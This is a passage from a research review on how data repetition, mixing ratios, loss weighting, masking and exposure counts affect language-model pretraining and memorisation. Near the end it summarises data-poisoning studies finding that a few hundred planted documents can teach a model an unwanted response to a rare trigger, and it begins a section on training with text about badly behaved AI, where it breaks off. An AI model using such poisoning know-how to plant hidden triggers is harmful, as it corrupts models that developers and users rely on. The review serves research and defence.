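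Ettinger and colleagues tested the upsampling curve on billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, imitating the amount of repetition in the full run. The curve gave a code score of 0.719, where lower is better. Keeping only the top 30% of pages, with 1.8 repeats, gave 0.880, and keeping only the top 5%, with 11.1 repeats, gave 0.930. The curve also did best on question answering and mathematics.

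The size of that advantage is uncertain. In a separate comparison, upsampling alone scored 0.809 on code, adjusting topics alone scored 0.872, and the combination chosen for Olmo 3 scored 0.783. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) provides some outside support for the direction of the result, as it also found that setting each document's count with a quality classifier worked better than relying on duplicate counts.

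### Why ratios from small experiments can fail

If developers keep the ratio fixed and lengthen the run, a small source repeats more. The exposure formula makes this obvious, but a short experiment can easily hide it. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how much it matters by mixing FineWeb with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles totalling 117 million tokens. For runs of several lengths, they looked for the ratio that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best ratios and the exposure counts they imply are:

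| Tokens in the run | Best WikiText ratio | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

The best ratio fell by a factor of nearly seven, while the best number of passes only a little more than doubled. A developer who copied the best ratio from the shortest run to the longest would have trained on WikiText alone for 32 passes. Repeated text becomes less useful with each pass, so fresh web pages would have helped more.

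Zhou and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the source along with the run. A test with one-sixteenth of the tokens uses one-sixteenth of WikiText's documents, so the two factors cancel in the formula for r. The shortest run then gave an optimal WikiText ratio of 5%, compared with the true optimum of 15%. Zhou and colleagues report this as an error of 0.10, down from 0.85 without the correction. The error is still large in terms of exposure, because WikiText would get 1.6 passes instead of 4.8.

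Extrapolating from two ordinary runs of different lengths was about as accurate as correcting a single run. Counting one run at each length, the extrapolation used 19% of the target's tokens, against 6% for the single corrected run. The correction therefore saves perhaps two-thirds of the tokens, but developers can manage without it if they can train at more than one length. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction made the single-run prediction worse.

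It also doesn't deal with a change in model size, because Zhou and colleagues used the same model size for the short and long runs. At the full length, their 30-million-parameter model did best with 75% WikiText, or about 24 passes. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar shift with a different design. In every run, they took 80% of the tokens from a 100-million-token sample of scientific and mathematical text, and they lengthened the run to increase the number of passes. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8, but a 520-million-parameter model did clearly better with 8, even though the 8-pass run had half as many tokens.

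Olmo 3's method only partly avoids these problems. A proxy model trained on 3 billion tokens, 2.6% of them from mathematical web pages, uses less than 80 million of the 34 billion such tokens available, so it need not repeat any. The full mix repeats those pages 4.5 times. The regression therefore estimates the value of mostly fresh text, and the cap on repeats is a crude correction added afterwards. Zhou and colleagues say they know of no published method that uses how often each source is repeated as an input to the prediction.

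### Weighting the loss

Developers can also change how much a source counts without changing how often it appears, by multiplying its loss by a weight w. Resampling examples and reweighting them are two long-established ways of making the same statistical correction, as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) explains. If gᵢ is the average gradient for source i, the expected gradient of a batch is

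Σᵢ hᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

Doubling hᵢ has the same effect on source i's term as doubling wᵢ. In practice the batch size is fixed, so doubling hᵢ also leaves less room in the batch for other sources.

Upweighting a source's loss produces a noisier gradient than upsampling the source. Suppose a batch contains n independent sequences from a source, each with loss weight w and an unweighted gradient of variance σ². Their summed contribution has variance n w² σ². Including k times as many sequences multiplies that variance by k, while multiplying the loss by k multiplies it by k². Upweighting therefore produces k times the variance for the same expected gradient. The difference vanishes if the extra sequences are copies of the same text in the same batch, since two copies have the same effect as one copy with double weight. Olmo 3's training program shortened any batch gradient that exceeded a fixed length,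 and such clipping can cancel part of a large weight's effect.

The evidence on whether sampling or loss weighting trains better models is mixed. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that drawing equal numbers of sequences from every domain and weighting their losses gives a poorer training signal than sampling in the desired proportions. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) kept the mixture fixed and found that weighting the losses of two domains 1:2 improved scores on both general knowledge and school mathematics. Changing the mixture had improved one score but lowered the other.

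The disagreement may arise because some domains are more varied than others. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) points out that when texts in a domain are similar, their gradients are too, so a few samples are enough to estimate the average gradient. A high loss weight would then add little noise, but in a varied domain it could make a few unrepresentative documents count heavily.

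Some training methods deliberately separate exposure from weight by drawing some examples more often and reducing their loss weight to compensate. A document drawn three times as often carries a third of the weight each time, so its expected total contribution to the gradient doesn't change. The expected gradient therefore stays the same, and *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) shows that drawing examples in proportion to the size of their gradients minimizes the noise in the gradient.

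### Tokens that don't count towards the loss

Setting a token's weight to zero is called masking. A masked token still serves as context for later ones, but the model's prediction of it doesn't count toward the loss. Masking is common in fine-tuning on conversations, where developers want the model to learn the assistant's replies and not the user's questions. OLMo 2's fine-tuning stage, for example, computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens. If a phrase appears a thousand times in users' questions, none of those occurrences directly trains the model to produce it.

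Ai2 also masks some pretraining text to reduce sudden jumps in the loss and gradient. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's developers investigated such jumps during training and found many sequences with long runs of repeated tokens. The same sequence might cause a jump in one data order and not in another, but removing these sequences made jumps less frequent on average. The developers dropped affected documents from the data and added a check to the training program that masks any such sequences that remain.

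If any pattern of 1 to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row, the program sets the loss to zero for the entire training sequence, including the ordinary text around the pattern. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, which lets other developers train on Olmo 3's data, applies the same rule by default. Olmo 3's sequences are 8,192 tokens long, so one long row of identical symbols in a table could remove the training signal from all 8,192. Because the program joins documents end to end, some of those tokens may belong to an unrelated document.

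Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) observed this effect while studying a different question in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the midtraining of a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with 7,814 chosen documents inserted, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. The filter masked 43 of the 24,081 sequences that carried the inserted text, or about 0.2%. Two documents contributed no gradient because each occurred only once, in a single sequence that was masked. The masked share could be higher for sources full of tables or machine-generated logs. A search of the training stream would still count every masked document as an exposure.

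## What repeated passes over the same text are worth

Training on a document ten times rarely has ten times the effect of training on it once. A second pass over a text usually improves a model's general predictions almost as much as new text would. Later passes help less and eventually make those predictions worse, even as the model gets better at reproducing the repeated text. The value of a repeat therefore depends on whether one is measuring the model's general ability or its knowledge of that document.

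### Early findings

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from repeating a smaller set of text. Repeating a fairly large set a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny set a great many times, but the damage was severe in between. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model about as bad at predicting new text as a model with half as many parameters.

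Results were worst when the model's loss on the repeated set approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorising the set used much of the model's capacity. Repetition damaged copying more than general prediction. They tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a model should predict easily after the first few copies. With 3% repeated tokens at the worst repeat count, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, they lost the equivalent of at most 15% of their parameters.

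In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got a more reassuring result by repeating the whole training set instead of a small part of it. Up to about four epochs, or full passes, gave nearly the same loss as an equally long run on fresh text. They described the declining value of repeats with a formula that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain and then criticise. It converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

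D_eff = U × [1 + a(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/a))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and a is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. If a is 15, for example, four passes are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

This effective amount then replaces the number of training tokens, D, in a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, often called the Chinchilla law:

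L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

This formula is wrong for heavy repetition, because it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss on a small dataset starts to rise if training repeats it too often.

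### The value and cost of a repeated token

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training on repeated text with two baselines. The first was a single pass over the same unique text, to measure what the repeats added. The second was a run of the same length using only fresh text, which shows how far repeats fall short of new text.

For the first comparison, let U_eq be the amount of fresh text that would give the same held-out loss as the repeated run. The average value of a repeated token is then

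η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D = RU is the total number of training tokens. The value is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. In one run, a model of about 59 million parameters went through 25 billion tokens twice and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. The same model reached 1.0296 on 50 billion fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong estimated that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have matched the repeated run, so the second pass did the work of 21.2 billion tokens and η was 0.85. Such estimates are imprecise when the loss is changing slowly. An error of 0.002 in the loss could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

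The main experiment covered models of 23 to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 passes over Common Crawl text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With eight passes, a repeated token was worth an average of about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5.

Against the second baseline, the extra loss in bits per byte closely followed

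ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

So z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The parameter count, N, includes the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. Training on 20 tokens per parameter is a common reference point for efficient use of computing power. A model that does this in four passes has five unique tokens per parameter and three extra passes, so z = 3/5 = 0.6. The extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the loss in the example above. This agrees with the finding that four passes raise the loss very little.

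The same formula gives these costs for other numbers of passes:

| Passes | z at 20 tokens per parameter | Extra loss | z at 300 tokens per parameter | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

The length of the run is fixed within each column, so more passes also mean less unique text. Doubling the number of passes therefore at least quadruples z.

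Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of passes at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones. It hardly depended on model size and was approximately

R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured values at 20 tokens per parameter and below were slightly lower, between 4.0 and 5.3. The definition averages over all repeats, so the last pass is already worth less than half by then.

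The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula gives about nine passes, which is more than Ai2's limit of seven copies for its best web pages. But Olmo 3 is almost 90 times the size of the largest model used to derive the formula, and Ai2 repeated only part of its data. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, a common technique that slightly shrinks the parameters throughout training and makes repetition less harmful.

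Repetition harms training sooner on some kinds of text than on others. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss generally rose more on sources with more predictable tokens.

### When extra passes do harm

Eighty of Chai and Xiong's runs had a matching run that passed over the same text only once. In 21 of these pairs, the repeated run ended with the higher loss, so the model would have been better if training had stopped after one pass. A formula that only discounts repeated text can't produce this outcome, because even the largest discount makes repeats worthless rather than harmful.

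Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training text that don't help with other text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

The last term is a constant P multiplied by the quantity Chai and Xiong later called z. This version fitted runs of up to 16 passes much better than the 2023 formula, and versions with more constants fitted better still.

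They also tested the formulas as guides to spending a fixed amount of computing power on 500 million unique tokens. For each formula, they trained the model that it predicted would do best:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Repeats lose value (2023) | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Repeats carry a penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

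A larger model overfits faster, but with the computing budget fixed it also makes fewer passes, and here that was the better choice.

The size of the penalty depends on the training method. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that Lovelace and colleagues kept such settings the same for models of every size, and that this leads to poor recommendations. The constants in these formulas are therefore best treated as specific to one training recipe.

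### A small set repeated many times

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reused the design of Hernandez and colleagues but matched each run's length to the model's size. Repeats made up 10% of the training tokens in every run, and only the number of repeats changed. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters and 6.9 billion training tokens, this could mean repeating 69 million tokens 10 times or 690,000 tokens 1,000 times.

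The damage was again greatest at intermediate repeat counts. The 344-million-parameter model did worst with about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token set, and a 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token set. Even then, the loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats.

That small difference corresponds to a large amount of computation, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repeats:

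L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Solving for C gives the computation that would have produced a given loss without repeats. At the repeat count that hurt it most, the largest model did no better than a model trained without repeats using 67% as much computation, so repetition wasted a third of the computation. For the smallest model, repetition wasted 19%.

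If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the waste should have been closer to 10%, their share of the run, so they must also have interfered with learning from the rest of the data. The exact fraction wasted is less certain because it comes from a three-constant curve fitted to only six runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the peak at intermediate counts the more robust finding.

One proposed explanation is statistical and would apply to many kinds of model. Suppose a program learns to predict a number from several inputs but can observe only some of them. The hidden inputs act as noise. This noise partly cancels out across r different examples, but it is identical in r copies of one example, so its contribution to the variance grows with r² instead of r. A few copies have little effect, and even a huge number of copies uses up little of the program's flexibility if very few examples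 are repeated. Repetition does harm when there are enough repeated examples to use up much of that flexibility and enough copies of each to dominate the fit. In simulations, this simple setup produced the same peak.

In these runs, the most damaging repeat count was almost inversely proportional to model size. If the trend held at 32 billion parameters, about two repeats would do the most damage, which is hard to reconcile with Chai and Xiong's experiments, where a second pass had nearly its full value. Hernandez and colleagues had made a similar extrapolation for models the size of GPT-3, but warned that it assumed a fixed 100 billion training tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues also advise against using their trend for exact predictions about very large models.

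### Scarce sources in a mixture

Developers who want a model to learn a less common language or a specialised subject may have no new text and need to repeat the text they have. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited target source, such as 50 million tokens of German, with English web text that never repeated, and looked for the ratio that gave the lowest loss on held-out German.

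At the best mixing ratio, training repeated the German text up to 15 to 20 times, depending on the model and the amount of German available. Results for French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers were similar. The repeated text often made up only a small part of the run. With 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German in the run was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model but only 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model, whose run was over five times as long.

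To predict the best ratio, Sedova and colleagues apply the 2023 discount to the target source alone:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_target,eff

As before, h is the mixture ratio. D_target,eff is the discounted amount of target text, and τ is the value of a target token relative to a token of ordinary text. The first term keeps growing with the length of the run even after further repeats of the German add nothing. Sedova and colleagues think the fresh English text also limits overfitting. Following the formula's recommendations wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, while a formula that treated repeats as fresh text wasted 88%.

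Training repeatedly on a small set of excellent pages worked less well than training on a larger set of good ones. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on the top 1% of pages by quality score (26 million tokens) reached a loss of 2.80, while one trained on pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles reached 2.33. Ai2 likewise found that its upsampling curve did better than repeating only the best pages many times.

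### Why the results differ

The best number of passes can be 4 in one study and 20 in another because the repeats replace different things:

| Study | Text repeated | What the repeats replace | Text used to measure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | The whole training set | Fresh text of the same kind | The same kind |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | A small set, 10% of the tokens | Fresh text of the same kind | The same kind |
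| Sedova and colleagues | One scarce source | Text of another kind | The scarce source |

For a developer with only one German corpus, the alternative to repeating it is to train on more English, which improves the model's German less. Twenty passes can therefore be worthwhile even though they may be much worse than one pass over twenty times as much German. The optimum that Sedova and colleagues found is for the model's German, and this doesn't show whether the repeats made its English slightly worse.

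Studies also disagree about whether larger models tolerate more repetition or less, and Chai and Xiong trace this to what each experiment held fixed. The formula for z multiplies the number of parameters by the number of extra passes and divides by the amount of unique text. With the same text and number of passes, a model ten times as large has a z ten times as high. With 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, while one with 2 billion reached it after fewer than 4. This fits the earlier result from Wang and Kanamori, whose larger model did best with fewer passes over the same 100 million tokens.

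When unique text grew in proportion to model size, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for every model from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A large developer that collects more data for each larger model therefore has little reason to lower its repeat limit. A developer that has already used all the available court opinions or Swahili web pages does have reason to lower its limit for those texts as its models grow.

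Repeating part of the data also does less harm than the formula for a whole corpus suggests. When Chai and Xiong drew a fraction of the tokens from a repeated subset, scaling the formula by that fraction overestimated the harm about fourfold. They tested up to 32 repeats, well below the counts that did the most harm in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments.

In fine-tuning, repeated examples can be worth more than new ones, the reverse of the usual ranking. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. For the same number of updates, many passes over 200 examples gave better reasoning scores than one pass over a larger set, and did less damage to the model's general knowledge. A pretrained model may already have most of the necessary knowledge, so a few examples of how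 to use it could be enough.

### Spacing the repeats

Two runs that train on each document the same number of times can still have very different results. Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion tokens into shards. In some runs the model went through all the shards before repeating any, and in others it trained on each shard several times in a row. The consecutive repeats raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, almost 40 times the increase worked out above for four spaced passes. Reshuffling the shards between passes changed the loss by less than 0.01.

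Consecutive repeats did not leave the model with a better memory of its training text either. A model normally predicts text it has trained on better than text it hasn't. For a 511-million-parameter model with eight repeats, this advantage was 0.10 bits per byte when the repeats were spaced and 0.005 when they were consecutive. Presumably the model had largely forgotten the earlier shards by the end of training.

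Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how fast this forgetting happens. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repeats, then tested copies saved at several points on text from earlier in their training. The model's advantage was greatest on text it had seen about 150 million tokens before, and most of that advantage disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens after it saw the text. The rate of forgetting was the same early and late in training.

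A repeat that comes after this window should therefore teach the model almost as much as new text. In another experiment, Zuo and colleagues repeated a set of 4 billion tokens in a fixed order, and held-out loss fell at the same rate as with fresh data. With smaller sets, which repeated sooner, the model quickly overfit. But a larger set is also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap between repeats.

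The same difficulty affects their experiment with 800 million tokens of mathematics problems. Test scores peaked after about 30 passes when added web text brought each pass to 850 million tokens, and after about 175 when it brought each pass to 1.6 billion. The additional web text increased both the spacing between repeats and the variety of the training text.

In a large pretraining run with a random order, repeated copies usually land far enough apart without any planning. Seven copies of a page scattered over Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would typically be hundreds of billions of tokens apart. Such gaps are about a hundred times the length of the window for the model Zuo and colleagues tested, though larger models may remember text for longer. Spacing matters more in short training stages and in continued training on new material. For continued training, *When to Review* (2026) proposes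 bringing back older examples that the model currently predicts badly, and reports that this recovers knowledge that ordinary continued training loses.

### Memorising the repeated text

Repeating a text helps a model less and less in predicting other text, but the model keeps getting better at predicting the repeated text itself. In Chai and Xiong's runs with small models and 1 billion unique tokens, the advantage on training text widened with more passes, and did so before held-out loss began to rise. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extractable memorisation (the ability to reproduce training text word for word) the best-supported finding in the research it reviews. Larger models need fewer repeats to memorise a text.

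In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions into the training data, choosing at random how many times each would appear, from 0 to 256. Random assignment matters because a sentence that is common on the web may also be simple, and so easy to predict without memorisation.

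The inserted texts made up only 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs. Repeating them affected what the models memorised, but the models did no worse on general tests than models trained without them, so a developer looking only at benchmark scores would not have noticed the repeats.

The models memorised a text better the more often it appeared relative to the length of the run. A password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. The rough measure of effective weight given earlier, the sum of gradient steps, would miss this because training longer on other text doesn't reduce the sum. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget a text that stops appearing. An exposure count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the run.

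*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared billion-parameter models trained with different batch sizes and found that larger batches increased word-for-word memorisation, especially of sequences seen more than 32 times. At high repeat counts, the difference between the largest and smallest batches was about 90 tokens in a 500-token continuation.

It is less clear how few repeats are enough for a model to memorise a text. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how models change during training, concludes that true word-for-word memorisation requires many repeats. Many texts that a model seems to have memorised after one exposure follow a template or a common pattern, so the model can reconstruct them. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia, a family of open research models, memorised some sequences that appear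 only a few times in its training data. Its analysis suggests that memorisation depends both on a sequence's own appearances and on how the rest of the training data interacts with it.

Counting whole documents can also miss repeated phrases. In fine-tuning experiments, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that whether a model memorised a sequence depended on how much of it recurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Emails, for example, share headers, disclaimers and forwarded passages. An email that occurs once may contain a disclaimer that occurs a thousand times, and the model could memorise the disclaimer but not the rest of the email.

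*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secret codes in fine-tuning data and found that the same number of appearances could produce different amounts of memorisation, depending on their position and spacing. When a code was visible in the model's input, even many repeats produced little memorisation, presumably because the model could copy the code instead of remembering it. Redacting the code from the input made memorisation much stronger.

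## How model behaviour responds to the amount of a given text

Experiments have found that a model can train on a fact thousands of times without learning it, but can also learn a behaviour from a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions. These results appear to conflict on whether a text's effect depends on its share of training or on the number of times it appears.

### A threshold for learning facts

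In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on educational web pages mixed with invented biographies. Each biography used five sentences to give a person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer. These details were chosen at random, so a model could only know them by remembering them. The order and wording of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. To test a model, Gu and colleagues gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact answer.

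A model with 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million biographies in the mix. When biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens, it got less than 0.5% of the answers right, which is what guessing would achieve. At 40%, it got about 80% right. Accuracy rose less abruptly for a 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies, shown here as averages of three runs:

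| Biographies' share of the mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training did not make up for a small share of biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments. They kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times as long and the larger one four times as long. By the end, the smaller model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger about 200 times, but both still scored close to zero. The 410-million-parameter model that scored 80% had trained on each biography only about 100 times.

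Exposure count predicted learning when the share was high. Above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training the small model needed, so it reached a given accuracy after about the same number of exposures. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

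Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, though the training runs were very short. Their task, calculating the slope of the line through two points, requires a method instead of stored facts. One model trained on fewer than 5% of the possible problems and solved 60% of the test problems, so it can't have been recalling the answers.

The composition of the training data can also affect how a model does a task. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds that models learn to compare entities in three phases, and shows in controlled experiments that the data determines which phases occur and when. Ai2's OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, go through the same phases.

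### Why a small share can teach nothing

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited amount of information a model can store, but the biographies would easily have fitted. By an earlier estimate that they cite, a model stores about two bits per parameter, or 820 million bits for the larger model here. The cities, universities, subjects and employers in all 1.28 million biographies come to about 39 million bits, and adding the birth dates would still leave the total far below that limit.

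What matters in their account is where the next bit of storage reduces the loss most. Let h be the biographies' share of the mix and p the frequency of one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the overall loss by hp. The alternative is to use the bit for patterns in the web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, the fact is worth storing only when

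hp > (1 − h) αA / M^(α+1)

The threshold for a fact's frequency in the whole mix depends on the benefit of giving web text a little more capacity. This benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. Below the threshold, the model that minimises the loss stores none of the biographies, however long training lasts. The derivation assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, which real training only approximates.

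When h is small, the threshold frequency should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing in biographies that appeared at widely different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the web-text loss. With the measured exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The inequality also implies that discarding some of the biographies should help, because each remaining one then appears more often. The next table covers the 410-million-parameter model. The accuracies are those that Gu and colleagues report, and the frequencies follow from the sizes of their runs:

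| Share of the mix | Biographies kept | Appearances of each | Appearances per billion tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, longer run | All | 200 | 1.6 | Near zero |
| 30% | All | 75 | 2.3 | 0.45% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 80 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 56.25% | 89 | 2.8 | 39.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 100 | 3.1 | 37.5% |
| 40% | All | 100 | 3.1 | About 80% |
| 20% | 25% | 200 | 6.3 | 23.5% |

The accuracies evidently count discarded biographies as failures, so 37.5% with half the biographies kept means that the model learned about three-quarters of those it trained on. That is close to the 80% in the row with the same frequency and twice the share. Each biography appears 200 times in two of the rows, but the model learned almost nothing in one and about 94% of what it trained on in the other. The threshold is roughly 2.5 to 2.8 appearances of each biography per billion tokens, regardless of the source's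 overall share.

The model learned almost nothing from the corpus with 800,000 biographies, but about 40% of the full set from the one with 720,000. Ranking the two corpora by the number of biographies a search finds would therefore put them in the wrong order.

A similar method worked on real text. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies, added compressed one-line versions amounting to 30% of the original tokens, and kept the total share of biographical text the same. The model learned about 20 times as many facts. Each fact took fewer tokens to state, so it came up more often in the same share of text.

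If the trend held for a model the size of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the threshold would be about 150 times lower, or roughly 95 appearances in 5.5 trillion tokens. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. When Gu and colleagues ran a similar calculation in reverse, estimating GPT-4's size from the obscurity of the facts it could reproduce, their 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

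Thresholds will also be harder to see in ordinary corpora. The invented biographies are all alike, so they cross the threshold together. Wikipedia's facts vary widely in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may acquire them one by one, so that the total rises smoothly. The sharp jump should still occur for each individual fact.

### When a fixed number of documents is enough

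In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the same few hundred documents, planted in the training data to teach models an unwanted response to a rare cue, worked about equally well at every model size tested. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted documents made up only about two of every million training tokens in the largest model.

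This experiment also had a threshold, since a set less than half as large failed, but the threshold was a number of documents rather than a share of the data. When Souly and colleagues taught a similar behaviour by fine-tuning, increasing the other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

### Reconciling share and count

Part of the disagreement comes from how developers scale up training. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, the frequency needed to learn a fact falls with model size M as 1/M^1.15. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to M, the number of appearances needed falls only as 1/M^0.15. Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would then reduce the required count by about a third. A required frequency can therefore look like a fixed count when models and data grow together.

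That doesn't fully explain Souly and colleagues' result, because they also varied the amount of data for models of the same size. Their smallest set of documents failed even in runs with half the usual data. A set two and a half times as large succeeded in runs with four times as much data as those, even though it made up a smaller share of the data and should have failed if frequency were decisive.

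The two experiments also differ in how much the model has to store. The planted documents all teach one response, so each adds evidence for the same small piece of information. The 1.28 million biographies contain 6.4 million unrelated details, and a document about one person doesn't help the model learn about another. Gu and colleagues' reasoning implies that a rule is worth storing at a very low frequency if it takes few bits and improves the prediction of many tokens. Like the biographies, the passages that Wei and colleagues inserted each have to be memorised separately, and a longer run did weaken the models' memory of them.

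The effect of a text may also depend on how much other text conflicts with it. A rare cue hardly occurs in the rest of the corpus, so the model learns little from ordinary documents about how to respond to it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which each training example, planted or ordinary, affects one of many coordinates, chosen at random. If there are about as many coordinates as examples, most coordinates receive no planted example and a few receive one. There may then be few ordinary examples to counteract a planted one. If there are far more examples than coordinates, each coordinate receives many examples of both kinds and the random variation averages out, so the natural measure is the planted examples' share of the total.

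These explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments varied storage and conflict separately. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and say that more complex ones might need more data. They also found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the response, and they didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. Their results don't establish that a few hundred documents of any kind can change a model's general conduct.

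### Adding and removing text about AI

A model's general conduct is harder to change in isolation because the relevant text is spread throughout the corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining, varying only the material about AI.

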